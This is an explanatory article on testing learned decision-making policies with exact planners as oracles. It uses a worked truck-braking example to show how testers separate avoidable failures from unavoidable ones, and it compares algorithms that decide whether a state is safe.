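# Exact planners as test oracles for learned decision-making policies

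## What does it mean to test a learned policy against a planner?

Warehouse robots, aircraft collision-avoidance systems and game-playing programs all act, observe what has changed, and act again. Researchers call the situation at any moment a state, and each available move an action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. An engineer can write the rule by hand or train a neural network to serve as the rule. The training usually uses reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions in a simulator and receives numerical rewards for good outcomes and penalties for bad ones.

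A planner chooses actions by searching a model, rather than having a ready answer for each state. The model describes which actions are possible in each state and what follows from them. The planner searches for actions that reach a goal or that avoid failure states, which are states its designers never want to occur. Some states are dead ends, from which the agent can no longer reach the goal.

Testing a learned policy against a planner means running the policy from some state and, if the run ends badly, using the planner to search for a way of acting from the same state that ends well. If one exists, the policy made a mistake somewhere. Otherwise, nothing could have succeeded from that state.

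Learned policies need this sort of testing because training does not guarantee how they will behave. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, point out that the logic of these policies is learned rather than coded, so the usual methods for checking software do not apply directly. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, describe the typical setup, in which goal states earn a positive reward, unsafe states earn a large negative one, and training maximises the expected total. A policy can score well on that average and still occasionally reach an unsafe state. Most tasks of interest also have far too many states to test every one.

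### The oracle problem

Testing a program requires inputs to run it on and a way to judge its outputs, which software engineers call a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden's work of 1978 and defines an oracle as a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour. The oracle is trivial for a program that squares numbers. For most programs, however, nobody has written down the right answer to every input, so a person ends up checking results by hand, which Barr and colleagues regard as a serious bottleneck in automated testing. Machine-learning components make the problem worse because people often use them where the correct output is not readily known, as *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) notes.

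Testers can recognize some errors without a specification. A word processor should not crash, so a tester can feed it random files and report every crash. Similarly, a tester can run a policy and report a problem whenever the robot falls over or the car hits something. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual oracle in policy testing in similar terms, as a function that takes the record of a run and returns pass or fail.

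The analogy breaks down in one respect, because a policy can fail without being defective. A word processor that crashes on a strange file has a defect, but a car can crash even with a good driver. Enişer (2025), in *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*, gives the examples of traffic that leaves no way to avoid a collision and ground too rough for a walking robot to keep its balance. Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, in *Debugging a Policy* (2022), raised this objection to earlier work on testing, which only looked for circumstances that lead to failure. That approach makes sense only if the designers have ensured that every failure is avoidable.

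The right fix for a failure depends on whether the fault lies in the agent or its environment. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a warehouse robot that repeatedly fails to deliver packages. The robot's model of the warehouse may leave out the slippery tiles, in which case better modelling or training will help. But a pallet may instead be blocking every route, and then training won't help until someone moves it.

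How often are failures unavoidable? It depends heavily on the task and on where the test states come from. Steinmetz and colleagues tested neural policies on standard planning puzzles, starting from states that they generated by random walks. In puzzles where the agent can undo every action, all of the policies' failures were avoidable, as they had to be. In three puzzles with dead ends the picture was reversed. Only 4.6% of the failed test states in one of them, Floortile, had any solution. The figure for MatchingBlocksworld was 1.1%, and for Spanner it was zero. A tester who reported every failure in Spanner would have filed about 140 reports per problem instance, all of them wrong. (The random walks themselves wandered into many of these dead ends, so the percentages describe the test states and not how often the policies would get into trouble unaided.)

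Mehta and colleagues found a similar spread. In a grid world where an agent must reach a goal without stepping on lava, about 68% of generated tasks had no solution, and an agent that planned with an accurate model made no errors on the rest. For an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the same procedure found that only about 0.25% of tasks were impossible. When Jain and colleagues examined runs in which a learned policy had reached an unsafe state, they found at least one avoidable bad decision by the policy in 86% of them. A raw count of failures therefore doesn't show how often a policy was at fault unless someone checks which failures were avoidable.

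Regulators have run into the same difficulty. UN Regulation 157, the 2021 rule for approving automated driving systems, separates preventable traffic scenarios, where the system has to avoid an accident, from unpreventable ones, where it can only make the accident less severe. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the regulation draws this line using two models of how a driver reacts in an emergency. This standard is milder than one based on a planner, because some sequence of steering and braking might have prevented a crash that the modelled driver could not.

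### A truck on a one-way line

We can do the planner's work by hand on a small example. It simplifies a benchmark from Jain and colleagues in which a truck carries packages along a line and sometimes fails when it tries to accelerate or brake. In our version there are no packages, and braking always works.

The truck has a position $x$ and a speed $v$, both whole numbers. On each move, the policy changes the speed by $-1$, $0$ or $+1$, and the truck then advances by the new speed, which can't be negative. The goal is to stand still at position 12, and passing 12 is a failure. A state is safe if some policy is certain to avoid failure from there.

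Suppose the truck brakes on every move. Its speeds run $v-1, v-2, \dots, 1, 0$, so it covers another $(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1 = v(v-1)/2$ units and comes to rest at

$$d(x,v) = x + \frac{v(v-1)}{2}.$$

Call this the stopping point. If it is at most 12, the state is safe, because braking avoids the failure. The other direction takes a little more work, since one has to rule out that some cleverer policy could do better than braking. Consider how each move changes $d$:

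- Braking leaves $d$ as it was. The truck advances by $v-1$, and the distance it still needs for stopping shrinks by the same amount. (At speed 0 nothing changes at all.)
- Holding the speed raises $d$ by $v$.
- Accelerating raises $d$ by $2v+1$.

No move lowers the stopping point $d$, so once $d$ exceeds 12, it stays above 12. The truck then either comes to rest past the limit or keeps advancing at least one unit per move until it passes 12. A state is therefore safe exactly when $x + v(v-1)/2 \le 12$. The last safe position is 11 at speed 2, 9 at speed 3, 6 at speed 4 and 2 at speed 5.

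A bad policy that starts at rest at position 0 and accelerates on every move passes through the states $(1,1)$, $(3,2)$, $(6,3)$ and $(10,4)$, written as position and speed, and then overshoots. The stopping points for these states are 1, 4, 9 and 16. The truck was still safe at $(6,3)$, and holding its speed there would have kept it safe, with a stopping point of exactly 12. Accelerating at $(6,3)$ made the overshoot unavoidable. If the policy had braked from $(10,4)$ onwards, the truck would still have crossed the line on the next move, at 13, and would have been recorded as braking as hard as it could at the moment of failure.

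In this example the unsafe states are also the dead ends, because from any safe state the truck can stop at or before 12 and then, if it is short of the goal, move forward at speed 1. In other problems a safe state can be a dead end. A truck that runs out of fuel and stops at position 5 is safe but will never reach 12. Whether a state counts as recoverable therefore depends on the testing objective, the property the tester chooses to examine, such as avoiding failure, reaching the goal or keeping the cost low.

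### Sound and complete oracles

A state is a bug if some other policy would do better from there than the policy being tested (the next section defines this formally). An oracle is sound if every state it reports as a bug is one, and complete if it reports every bug among the states it is given.

The truck example shows how these oracles differ. Suppose the policy under test always accelerates and the objective is to avoid passing 12. The policy fails from all three states in the table. The first oracle reports a bug whenever the run fails. The second runs one other policy, which holds its speed for one move and then brakes, and reports a bug only if that policy avoids the failure. The third applies the formula.

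| State (position, speed) | Stopping point | "The run failed" | One rival policy | The formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 3) | 9 | bug | bug | bug |
| (9, 3) | 12 | bug | no report | bug |
| (10, 4) | 16 | bug | no report | no bug |

Reporting every failed run is complete here but unsound, since it counts $(10,4)$ as the policy's fault when no policy could have stopped in time. Comparison with a rival is sound, because the rival's success proves that success was possible. It is incomplete, because at $(9,3)$ the rival wastes one move and overshoots, although braking immediately would have prevented this. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) builds oracles from this idea, using other policies from the same training process as rivals. The formula is both sound and complete, and so is a planner that searches an accurate model to the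 end. Much of the research on policy testing aims only for soundness, because the full search can take too much computation.

In the general literature on software testing, Barr and colleagues use the two words the other way round. They apply the words to the behaviour that an oracle accepts as correct, so their "sound" oracle never accepts incorrect behaviour.

Testing also attempts less than formal verification or run-time blocking. A tester examines selected states and learns nothing certain about the others. Formal verification aims to cover the whole policy, either proving that it always respects a safety property or returning a counterexample. To do this, several of the methods that Mazouni and colleagues review require access to the inside of the network, a formal model of the task or a limit on the length of runs. A counterexample also does not by itself show that the failure was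 avoidable. Run-time blocking, often called shielding, overrules the policy in operation when it is about to do something dangerous, but certifies nothing about the policy itself. For the truck, a verifier would have to show that no run from any permitted starting state passes 12, while a tester might try fifty states. A blocker would compute the stopping point that each proposed move leads to, and brake instead if that point lay beyond 12.

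### Why learn a policy at all?

One reason to train a policy even when a planner can solve the same problem is speed. Choosing an action takes one evaluation of the network and no search, so a policy can act in real time, and a single policy may work across many instances of a problem. A planner used as an oracle can run slowly, possibly overnight, because it is needed only during testing. Learned policies are not always fast, though. The networks that Steinmetz and colleagues tested typically needed at least 0.2 seconds for each decision.

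The tested property can also be much easier to check than the task is to solve. Jain and colleagues train policies to reach a goal and stay safe on the way, but test them for safety alone. Deciding whether a truck can still stop doesn't require working out the best order in which to deliver its packages. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, answered almost all of their safety questions within a second, on problems with up to 80 whole-number variables. That is fast enough for testing but far too slow for controlling a car in traffic. A policy also needs more than safety to be useful, since a truck that never leaves position 0 is safe forever.

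This reply is unconvincing when the property being tested is as hard to check as the task is to solve. To decide whether a policy's plan is optimal, an exact oracle must in effect find an optimal plan, which Steinmetz and colleagues found completely infeasible on most of their benchmarks. Jain and colleagues observe that where optimal planning is feasible, there was no need to learn a policy.

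## When is a failure the policy's own fault?

A failure is the policy's own fault if another policy would have avoided it from the same state. Steinmetz and colleagues made this precise by giving each policy a score in each state. They write $V^\pi(s)$ for the value that policy $\pi$ achieves when it starts from state $s$, and $V^*(s)$ for the best value that any policy could achieve from there. The state $s$ is a bug in $\pi$ when

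$$|V^\pi(s)-V^*(s)|>0.$$

The testing-objective gap is the size of this difference. The testing objective determines what the value measures. The formulas are short when every action has one outcome, because a policy then has exactly one run from each state.

For reaching the goal, higher values are better:

$$V^\pi(s)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the run from } s \text{ reaches the goal}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

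For keeping cost low, lower values are better:

$$V^\pi(s)=\begin{cases}\text{total cost of the run's actions}&\text{if the run reaches the goal}\\\infty&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For avoiding failure, higher values are better again:

$$V^\pi(s)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the run never fails}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

No policy can reach the goal from a dead end, so the tested policy and the best policy both score 0 for reaching the goal and $\infty$ for cost. Because their scores agree, the state is not a bug. A tester who reports every failed run checks only that $V^\pi(s)=0$ and omits the other condition for a bug, that $V^*(s)=1$.

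A state can be a bug under one objective but not under another. Suppose the truck is at position 3 with speed 4, and each move costs 1. A cautious policy brakes to a stop at 9, then moves forward at speed 1 and stops at 12, taking eight moves in total. The quickest policy takes five: it brakes once, holds its speed for one move and then brakes three times. The cautious policy reaches the goal and never fails, so $(3,4)$ is a bug only under the cost objective, with a gap of 3.

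A tester need not use the policy's training objective. Steinmetz and colleagues argue for testing what a policy must get right. A learned driver, for example, must avoid crashes but isn't expected to find the fastest possible route.

It matters that the tester names the objective. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) counts a "crash" in the driving simulator CARLA when the car collides or hasn't reached its destination within 200 steps, so a car stuck behind a lorry goes into the same total as one that has hit a lamp post. *EAST* (2026), a method for testing robots in simulated copies of their surroundings, separates ordinary task failures from safety violations. It also catches cases where the robot completes its task but does something unsafe on the way.

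### Bugs without bad decisions

If a state is a bug, something goes wrong somewhere on the run from that state, but the policy's action in the state itself may be good. When a car accelerates towards a wall, the earlier states on its run are bugs too. In the example that Jain and colleagues give, these include the state where the car turned a corner 27 steps earlier.

It might seem more natural to call a state a bug only if the policy's action there belongs to no optimal policy. Steinmetz and colleagues considered this definition and rejected it, because a policy can pass the check in every state and still never reach the goal. Their counterexample has two states and a goal $g$:

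$$g \xleftarrow{\;b\;} s_1 \overset{a}{\longleftrightarrow} s_2 \xrightarrow{\;b\;} g$$

In states $s_1$ and $s_2$, action $b$ leads to the goal and action $a$ leads to the other state. Choosing $a$ in one state is fine if the policy chooses $b$ in the other, since the run still reaches the goal after a detour. But a policy that chooses $a$ in both states alternates between them forever.

The check misses this because it only compares each state with the next. Both states have a best value of 1, so no single move between them looks like a loss. For this policy, the comparison reduces to the equation $V(s_1)=V(s_2)$, which holds whether both values are 1 or both are 0, and the policy actually achieves 0. Equations like this, which relate a state's value to the values of its successors, are called Bellman equations. Steinmetz and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that these equations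 sometimes have more than one solution. Giving every move a cost of 1 would expose the policy, since going straight to the goal has a cost of 1 and the detour has a cost of 2. The problem remains if the moves around a cycle have zero cost.

### The decision that loses safety

Avoiding failure is easier in this respect, because a policy that loops forever without failing has met the objective. A state is unsafe if no policy is certain to avoid failure from it. A run that starts in a safe state and ends in failure must include a decision that takes it from a safe state to an unsafe one. Jain and colleagues call that decision a fault, so a policy that starts in a safe state and never commits a fault never fails.

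Their definition also covers non-deterministic actions, which have several possible outcomes that the agent doesn't choose between. It assumes the worst outcome each time:

$$V^\pi(s)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } s \text{ is a failure state}\\0&\text{if } s \text{ is a goal state}\\\max_{s'}V^\pi(s')&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $s'$ ranges over the possible outcomes of the policy's action in $s$. Here 1 is the bad value, and a run that continues forever without failing counts as 0. The best value $V^*(s)$ is the minimum over all policies. A state is safe if $V^*(s)=0$, and it is a bug if it is safe but $V^\pi(s)=1$. The pair $(s,\pi(s))$ is a fault if $s$ is safe and at least one possible outcome of $\pi(s)$ is unsafe. (Schmalz and Jain later simplified this by letting goal states loop back to themselves, so that only the failure states matter.)

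One truck policy holds its speed at $(3,4)$ and brakes in every other state. We can label its whole run using only the previous section's formula, under which a state is safe exactly when its stopping point is at most 12.

| State (position, speed) | Stopping point | Action | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 9 | hold | safe, a bug; holding is the fault |
| (7, 4) | 13 | brake | unsafe, not a bug |
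| (10, 3) | 13 | brake | unsafe, not a bug |
| (12, 2) | 13 | brake | unsafe, not a bug |
| (13, 1) | – | – | failure |

The truck brakes as hard as it can for three moves and still passes 12. The only mistake was to coast at $(3,4)$, where braking at once would have stopped it at 9.

Another policy brakes at $(3,4)$ and then holds its speed from $(6,3)$ onwards, passing through $(9,3)$ and $(12,3)$ before it overshoots. The state $(3,4)$ is a bug for this policy as well, although braking there was correct. Holding at $(6,3)$ was also harmless, since the stopping point at $(9,3)$ is exactly 12. The fault is holding again at $(9,3)$, which raises the stopping point to 15.

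When actions are deterministic, a run contains at most one fault, because every action available in an unsafe state leads to another unsafe state. When they are non-deterministic, the agent can return to a safe state by luck. Suppose the truck's brakes may fail once during a run, leaving its speed unchanged for that move. Then $(3,4)$ is unsafe, since a failed brake there leads to $(7,4)$. If the brakes work, the truck reaches $(6,3)$ with a stopping point of 9, and a later brake failure adds at most 3. The truck is then safe again, and it can commit a fault by coasting. A run can therefore contain several faults, though Jain and colleagues almost always found just one.

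Assuming the worst can excuse a reckless policy when an unlikely accident could make every policy fail. If the brakes can fail on any number of moves, no moving truck is safe, because they might fail every time. Every policy then gets the value 1 from $(3,4)$, including one that accelerates straight at the limit, so the state isn't a bug for any of them. A tester who knows how likely each outcome is can avoid this by using the probability of failure as the objective, which the definition of Steinmetz and colleagues allows. The accelerating policy would then score worse than the braking one.

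Jain and colleagues use "fault" to mean a bad decision, but *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2026) uses it for actions that the machine carries out wrongly. In that paper's benchmarks, the policy picks one action and the simulator sometimes executes a different one, so the decision may be sound even though the hardware is broken.

### How many decisions would have to change?

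Coasting at $(3,4)$ is easy to put right, because the policy brakes everywhere else. Other bugs go deeper. To measure this, Jain and colleagues take an alternative policy $\pi'$, follow each of its runs from $s$, and count the moves on which it acts differently from $\pi$. The distance between the two policies is the largest count on any run:

$$\delta_s(\pi,\pi')=\max_{\text{runs of }\pi'\text{ from }s}\#\{i:\pi'(s_i)\neq\pi(s_i)\}.$$

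A state is an $r$-bug if $\pi$ can fail from there and some policy within distance $r$ of $\pi$ is safe. For the coasting policy, $(3,4)$ is a 1-bug.

A policy that always accelerates needs more of its decisions changed. From $(6,3)$, the smallest fix takes four changes, holding once and then braking three times, which brings the truck to rest at the goal and ends the run. Three changes aren't enough, because the truck needs all three to brake to a stop, and it stops at 9, where the policy would accelerate again. If the task had no goal to end the run, a safe alternative would have to overrule this policy forever. The state would still be a bug, but not an $r$-bug for any finite $r$.

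Jain and colleagues suggest that $r$ could help experts judge how serious a bug is, since a bug that needs fewer changes may be easier to fix. This is reasonable when actions are deterministic. When they are non-deterministic, however, $r$ counts changes per run, and different runs may need changes in different states, so a 1-bug can require changes to the policy in many places. Jain and colleagues also tried counting changes across the whole policy, but this took too much computation. A considerable fraction of the bugs in their experiments could not be fixed even with one change allowed on every run.

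### Three meanings of "recoverable"

People call a state "recoverable" in at least three senses: the agent can still reach the goal, can still avoid failure, or can return to the state it started from. The truck at $(3,4)$ is recoverable only in the first two senses. It can reach the goal in five moves, and it can avoid failure by braking. But it can never return to position 3, because every move carries it forward by at least three units and it has no reverse gear.

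There are other cases where one of the properties holds and another doesn't. Mehta and colleagues show a grid in which every route to the goal crosses lava. An agent with an accurate model stays where it is, so it is safe but permanently stuck. A robot that knocks over a shelf may be able to drive back to its starting point, but the collision has still happened.

When the objective is to reach the goal, failures are easier to judge if the agent can undo every action. If the task was solvable at the start, the agent can always retrace its steps and follow the original solution, so every state it reaches is solvable. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore count any failure to reach the goal in such tasks as a bug, without searching for a plan. The truck can't undo its actions, and neither can most things that move at speed, so the tester has to work out whether a given state was still recoverable.

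### The case for counting every failure

Much of the research on testing learned policies treats each failed run as a finding, without checking whether any policy could have avoided the failure. For example, *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) uses an oracle that checks only whether the run enters a state that meets a failure condition. One advantage of this approach is that it needs a simulator but no model that a planner could search, so it works for city traffic and walking robots. Another is that it counts crashes no policy could have prevented. Those crashes still harm passengers, and an operator deciding whether to run the service at all needs to know how often crashes happen.

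Bad outcomes are better evidence of a policy's fault than odd decisions. In *MDPFuzz*, Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) forced a driving policy's steering hard left or hard right in randomly chosen frames, across 1,000 runs of 100 frames each. Changing one frame per run never caused a collision, and when they changed half of the frames, only 11.5% of the runs ended in one. A tester who reported every odd steering decision would mostly report ones that the policy could recover from.

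Counting failures can even catch a mistake that a planner misses. If a test starts the coasting truck at $(7,4)$, a perfect oracle reports no bug, because nothing could have stopped the truck from there. But the policy would itself have driven the truck to $(7,4)$ from $(3,4)$. A count of failures over complete journeys includes that crash, while an oracle finds the mistake only if it is queried about the earlier state.

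A count of failures doesn't show whether the policy was to blame, and the usual ways of finding more failures make this harder to judge. Lin and colleagues steer their tests towards the hardest tasks, with more vehicles on the road, larger obstacles or a higher starting speed. These tasks are close to impossible ones, which any policy would fail. For example, a truck that starts at position 3 can still stop in time at speed 4, but at speed 5 it stops at position 13, which is too late. Lin and colleagues restrict their tests to feasible cases, but that leaves open how to tell which cases are feasible.

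Researchers don't always agree on which failures are the policy's own fault. In Mountain Car, a standard exercise, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Lin and colleagues list a motionless start in the middle as the hard case to try, but Kang and colleagues exclude motionless starts at the bottom of the valley as invalid. A planner could settle the disagreement, since the car's state is just two numbers, position and velocity.

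Several of the researchers who count crashes also check that the crash was avoidable. Pang and colleagues call a crash a bug only if the starting state was solvable, and they argue for solvability by hand in each environment. In CARLA, the tested car starts at rest and the other vehicles won't drive into it, so it could always have avoided a collision by staying put. This argument wouldn't work if the car had to reach a destination. For a walking robot, they put flat ground between any two obstacles so that a good walker can get past. Such arguments justify counting every failure, but somebody has to redo them for each new environment.

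Betten and colleagues hold that failing a test nobody could pass is no evidence of a policy's quality, so they keep a test only if at least one of a set of trained policies passes it. Kang and colleagues warn that impossible tests inflate crash rates, but a CARLA test has 66 numerical settings with many hidden constraints between them, and they judged it impractical to check each test for feasibility. They therefore use a similar filter, counting a crash only if a second, independently trained policy completes the same task. Even this second policy, the most robust they had for CARLA, failed on 2.5% of random tests, so the check is incomplete, as is any comparison with another policy.

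## How does an exact oracle decide whether a state is recoverable?

If the objective is to avoid failure, a state is recoverable exactly when it is safe. The truck problem has a formula that separates safe states from unsafe ones. Most problems have no such formula, so the oracle has to search. The search algorithms differ mainly in where they start and what they store.

All of them solve the same equation. Let $V(s)$ be 1 if state $s$ is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Failure states have the value 1, and every other state satisfies

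$$V(s)=\min_{a}\,\max_{s'}\,V(s'),$$

where $a$ ranges over the actions available in $s$ and $s'$ over the possible outcomes of $a$. The maximum is 1 if even one outcome of the action is unsafe. The minimum is 0 if at least one action has only safe outcomes.

The equation describes a game in which the planner picks each action and an opponent who wants a failure picks the outcome. *Games on Graphs* (Giannetti, 2024) gives the standard proof that one of the two players can always force a win. So if no policy is certain to stay safe from a state, the opponent has a single way of choosing outcomes that defeats every policy.

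This is a Bellman equation, and like the one in the previous section it has more than one solution. If goal states loop back to themselves, $V=1$ everywhere is also a solution, because the minimum and maximum of a set of ones are both one. Jain and colleagues prove that the correct values are the smallest solution, and that repeatedly applying the equation from $V=0$ converges to them. In effect, every state counts as safe until the oracle proves it unsafe.

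### Value iteration

The simplest method, value iteration, gives the failure states the value 1 and all other states the value 0. It then applies the equation to every state, round after round, until nothing changes. These are the values for a few of the truck's states:

| State (position, speed) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (13, 1), a failure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
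| (12, 2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (10, 3) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (7, 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (6, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $(12,2)$ all three moves overshoot, so its value changes in the first round. From $(10,3)$ the truck can brake to $(12,2)$, which still had value 0 when the first round began, so the value of $(10,3)$ changes one round later. In general, an unsafe state's value changes in round $k$ if the truck can delay failure until its $k$-th move but no longer. The values of $(6,3)$ and $(3,4)$ never change, because braking there leads to other states whose values never change.

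Value iteration wastes computation by updating every state in every round, including states that the truck could never reach from the one in question. It also has to keep every state in memory.

### Spreading unsafety backwards

Prop-U, which Schmalz and Jain adapted from an algorithm for games of this kind, does away with the rounds. It keeps a queue of states that it has proved unsafe:

1. Put every failure state in the queue.
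2. Take a state out of the queue and cross off every action, in any state, that could lead to it.
3. If some state has now lost all its actions, that state is unsafe, so add it to the queue.
4. Repeat until the queue is empty. The states that never entered it are safe.

When Prop-U takes $(13,1)$ out of the queue, it crosses off accelerating at $(12,0)$, holding at $(12,1)$ and braking at $(12,2)$. The other two moves at $(12,2)$ lead to $(14,2)$ and $(15,3)$, which are also failures, so $(12,2)$ soon has no moves left and joins the queue. From there unsafety spreads to $(10,3)$ and then to $(7,4)$. It can't spread to $(9,0)$, because the truck can always stay there.

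A program can avoid rechecking a state's whole list of actions by keeping a count of those that remain and lowering it each time it removes one. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) describes a version of this method for games. With the count, the program processes each possible transition only once. If there are $m$ pairs of a state and an action available in it, and no action has more than $b$ outcomes, the total work is at most proportional to $bm$.

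Prop-U's first step is to queue every failing state, and there can be too many of them. Suppose a problem has 80 variables with 70 possible values each, and failure depends on just one variable. Each failing value of that variable can occur in $70^{79}$ states, all of which Prop-U would have to queue before doing anything else.

### Searching forwards from one state

The tester usually wants to know about one state, and a proof that it is safe can be very small. Suppose a search starts at $(3,4)$ and always tries braking first. It passes through $(6,3)$, $(8,2)$ and $(9,1)$ to $(9,0)$, where the truck stands still and braking again leaves it in the same state. The search has now returned to a state on its own path without visiting a failure state or the goal. The truck can stay at $(9,0)$ forever, so all five states are safe.

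The order in which the search tries the actions affects how many states it examines. If it tries accelerating first, then holding, then braking, it examines nine unsafe states, including $(8,5)$, $(7,4)$ and $(10,4)$, before it finds another safe policy. That policy brakes to $(6,3)$, holds to $(9,3)$ and then brakes to a stop at exactly 12. The verdict is the same, but the search has now examined 15 states, not counting the failures.

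Planning researchers developed forward searches like this for problems with probabilities and costs. Bonet and Hansen's *Heuristic Search for Planning under Uncertainty* compares the difference to that between Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest routes from one place to everywhere else, and A*, which looks for a single route and usually examines only a fraction of the map. Searching only a fraction of the possibilities is how programs can solve a Rubik's Cube optimally despite its $4.3\times10^{19}$ configurations.

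Jain and colleagues turned two of these searches into safety oracles by assigning a penalty of 1 for reaching a failure state and 0 for anything else. One of them, LAO\*, builds the best policy according to its current estimates, extends that policy wherever it leads to unexamined states, updates the estimates and repeats.

The other, LRTDP, simulates runs from the starting state and updates the value of each state it passes through. It labels a state "solved" once the values have settled there and in every state the current policy can reach from it. Later runs stop when they reach a solved state. Bonet and Geffner found in *Labeled RTDP* that these labels made convergence orders of magnitude faster.

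### TarjanSafe and the problem of cycles

Jain and colleagues also designed TarjanSafe, a search specifically for safety. It follows one path as deep as it can and backs up when it reaches a failure. If every outcome of an action looks safe, it accepts that action and ignores the alternatives. Otherwise, it tries the next action, and if none is left, the state is unsafe.

The difficult part is deciding what to remember. When the search returns to a state on its current path, it provisionally treats that state as safe, as it did with the truck at $(9,0)$. But the verdict on that state may still change. Consider three states, A, B and C, in a problem based on one from Schmalz and Jain:

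- A has two actions, one leading to B and the other to C.
- B has one action, which leads either to C or to a failure.
- C has one action, which leads to B.

All three states are unsafe. Suppose the search goes from A to B and then to C. The only action in C leads back to B, which is on the current path, so C looks safe. The search then backs up to B, examines the other outcome, and finds the failure. If it had already recorded C as safe, it would go back to A, try the action that leads to C, and wrongly conclude that A was safe.

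TarjanSafe avoids this mistake by tracking strongly connected components, which are sets of states where each state can reach all the others. It finds them using Robert Tarjan's 1972 algorithm. TarjanSafe records a "safe" verdict only for the state where it entered a component, and only once it has finished with that component, because the verdict then no longer depends on anything unfinished. It can record "unsafe" verdicts immediately, because the search assumes that every unfinished state is safe, and if no action works under that assumption, none works at all. In the example, it records B as unsafe and nothing for C. When it reaches C again through the second action in A, it finds that C leads only to B, and correctly concludes that both C and A are unsafe.

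This caution can be very expensive. Schmalz and Jain constructed a problem with a starting state, $d$ layers of two states each, and a final state. Every state has a single action. In the starting state and in each layer but the last, that action can lead to either of the two states in the next layer. Both states in the last layer lead to the final state, which leads back to the start:

$$s_0\rightarrow\{\text{2 states}\}\rightarrow\{\text{2 states}\}\rightarrow\cdots\rightarrow\{\text{2 states}\}\rightarrow s_{d+1}\rightarrow s_0.$$

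There are no failures, so every state is safe. But because the final state leads back to the start, all $2d+2$ states belong to one component, and TarjanSafe can't record any of them as safe until the search finishes. It therefore explores each state again every time another path leads there, and there are $2^d$ paths. With 40 layers, the problem has 82 states but about 1.1 trillion paths. At a million paths a second, the search would take nearly 13 days.

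Bonet and Geffner had to deal with a related difficulty in LRTDP, because cycles prevent a program from simply passing labels back from later states to earlier ones. Bonet and Hansen explain that if every state can lead back to the start state, no state can be labeled before the start state is.

### Policy iteration

Schmalz and Jain's own method, iPI (improved policy iteration), avoids this blow-up by accepting provisional verdicts and rechecking them later. Policy iteration means starting with some policy, finding where it goes wrong, changing it there and repeating.

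In each pass, iPI searches forwards from the state in question and examines each state at most once. If it meets a state again in the same pass, it treats that state as "maybe safe" and moves on. It marks a state as unsafe when every action available in that state has failed. It keeps the unsafe marks for later passes but discards the "maybe safe" verdicts at the end of each pass. iPI stops when a pass finds no new unsafe states, or when the state in question turns out to be unsafe.

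The example with states A, B and C shows why one pass isn't always enough. The first pass marks B as unsafe, but only after examining C and leaving it as "maybe safe", so it accepts the action from A to C. In the second pass, C leads to a state already marked unsafe, so iPI marks C as unsafe and then A. On the layered problem, a single pass examines all 82 states once, finds none unsafe and stops.

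Every pass except the last marks at least one new state as unsafe, so with $n$ states there can be at most about $n$ passes. Each pass costs at most $bm$, which gives a worst case of $bmn$. The algorithms compare as follows:

| Algorithm | Best case, if the state is safe | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Prop-U | number of failure states | $bm$ |
| TarjanSafe | size of the smallest safe policy | exponential in $m$ |
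| iPI | size of the smallest safe policy | $bmn$ |

The size of a policy here is the number of states it can reach from the state in question, which was five for the truck that stops at 9. Schmalz and Jain give TarjanSafe's worst case as at least $2^m$. Their layered example shows a weaker bound, since it has $m=2d+2$ and therefore $2^{m/2-1}$ paths, but this is still exponential.

The table gives the worst cases for Prop-U and iPI in terms of the number of states, $n$, which grows exponentially with the number of variables, so these bounds are much larger than they look. With 80 variables of 70 values each, $n$ is $70^{80}$, or about $4\times10^{147}$. No algorithm can take $n$ steps on a problem with that many states, let alone $bmn$. An oracle can solve such a problem only if it comes close to its best case, which is why Prop-U does worse in practice despite having the best worst-case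 guarantee.

It may be possible to improve on iPI. Researchers in program verification have long had algorithms that search forwards and still finish in linear time. *Efficient On-the-fly Algorithms for the Analysis of Timed Games* extends one of these, by Liu and Smolka, to games with clocks, and notes that the search may stop long before it has explored every state. When such a search relies on a state being safe, it records which earlier states depended on that. If the state later proves unsafe, the search rechecks only those earlier states and needs no further pass. In principle this combines a small best case with a worst case of $bm$, but Schmalz and Jain tested iPI only against TarjanSafe.

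Bacci, Bacci and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Fixed Points using Dependency Oracles*, solve systems of equations for one chosen unknown and skip any equation that can no longer affect it. (Their "oracles" are functions that identify such equations, not test oracles.) For the truck, this means ignoring the other moves at $(3,4)$ once we know braking is safe. Their prototype ran up to 20 times faster than existing tools.

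Schmalz and Jain describe how a tester can also use an ordinary planner by rewriting the problem slightly. Every action outside the failure states gets one extra possible outcome, an artificial goal, and the failure states become traps with no way out. Planners for this kind of problem usually assume that an outcome will eventually occur if it gets infinitely many chances. A policy that avoids failure forever is then bound to reach the artificial goal, while a policy that risks failure might end in a trap. Schmalz and Jain didn't test this approach, partly because their benchmarks use a different modelling language from the one the best planners accept.

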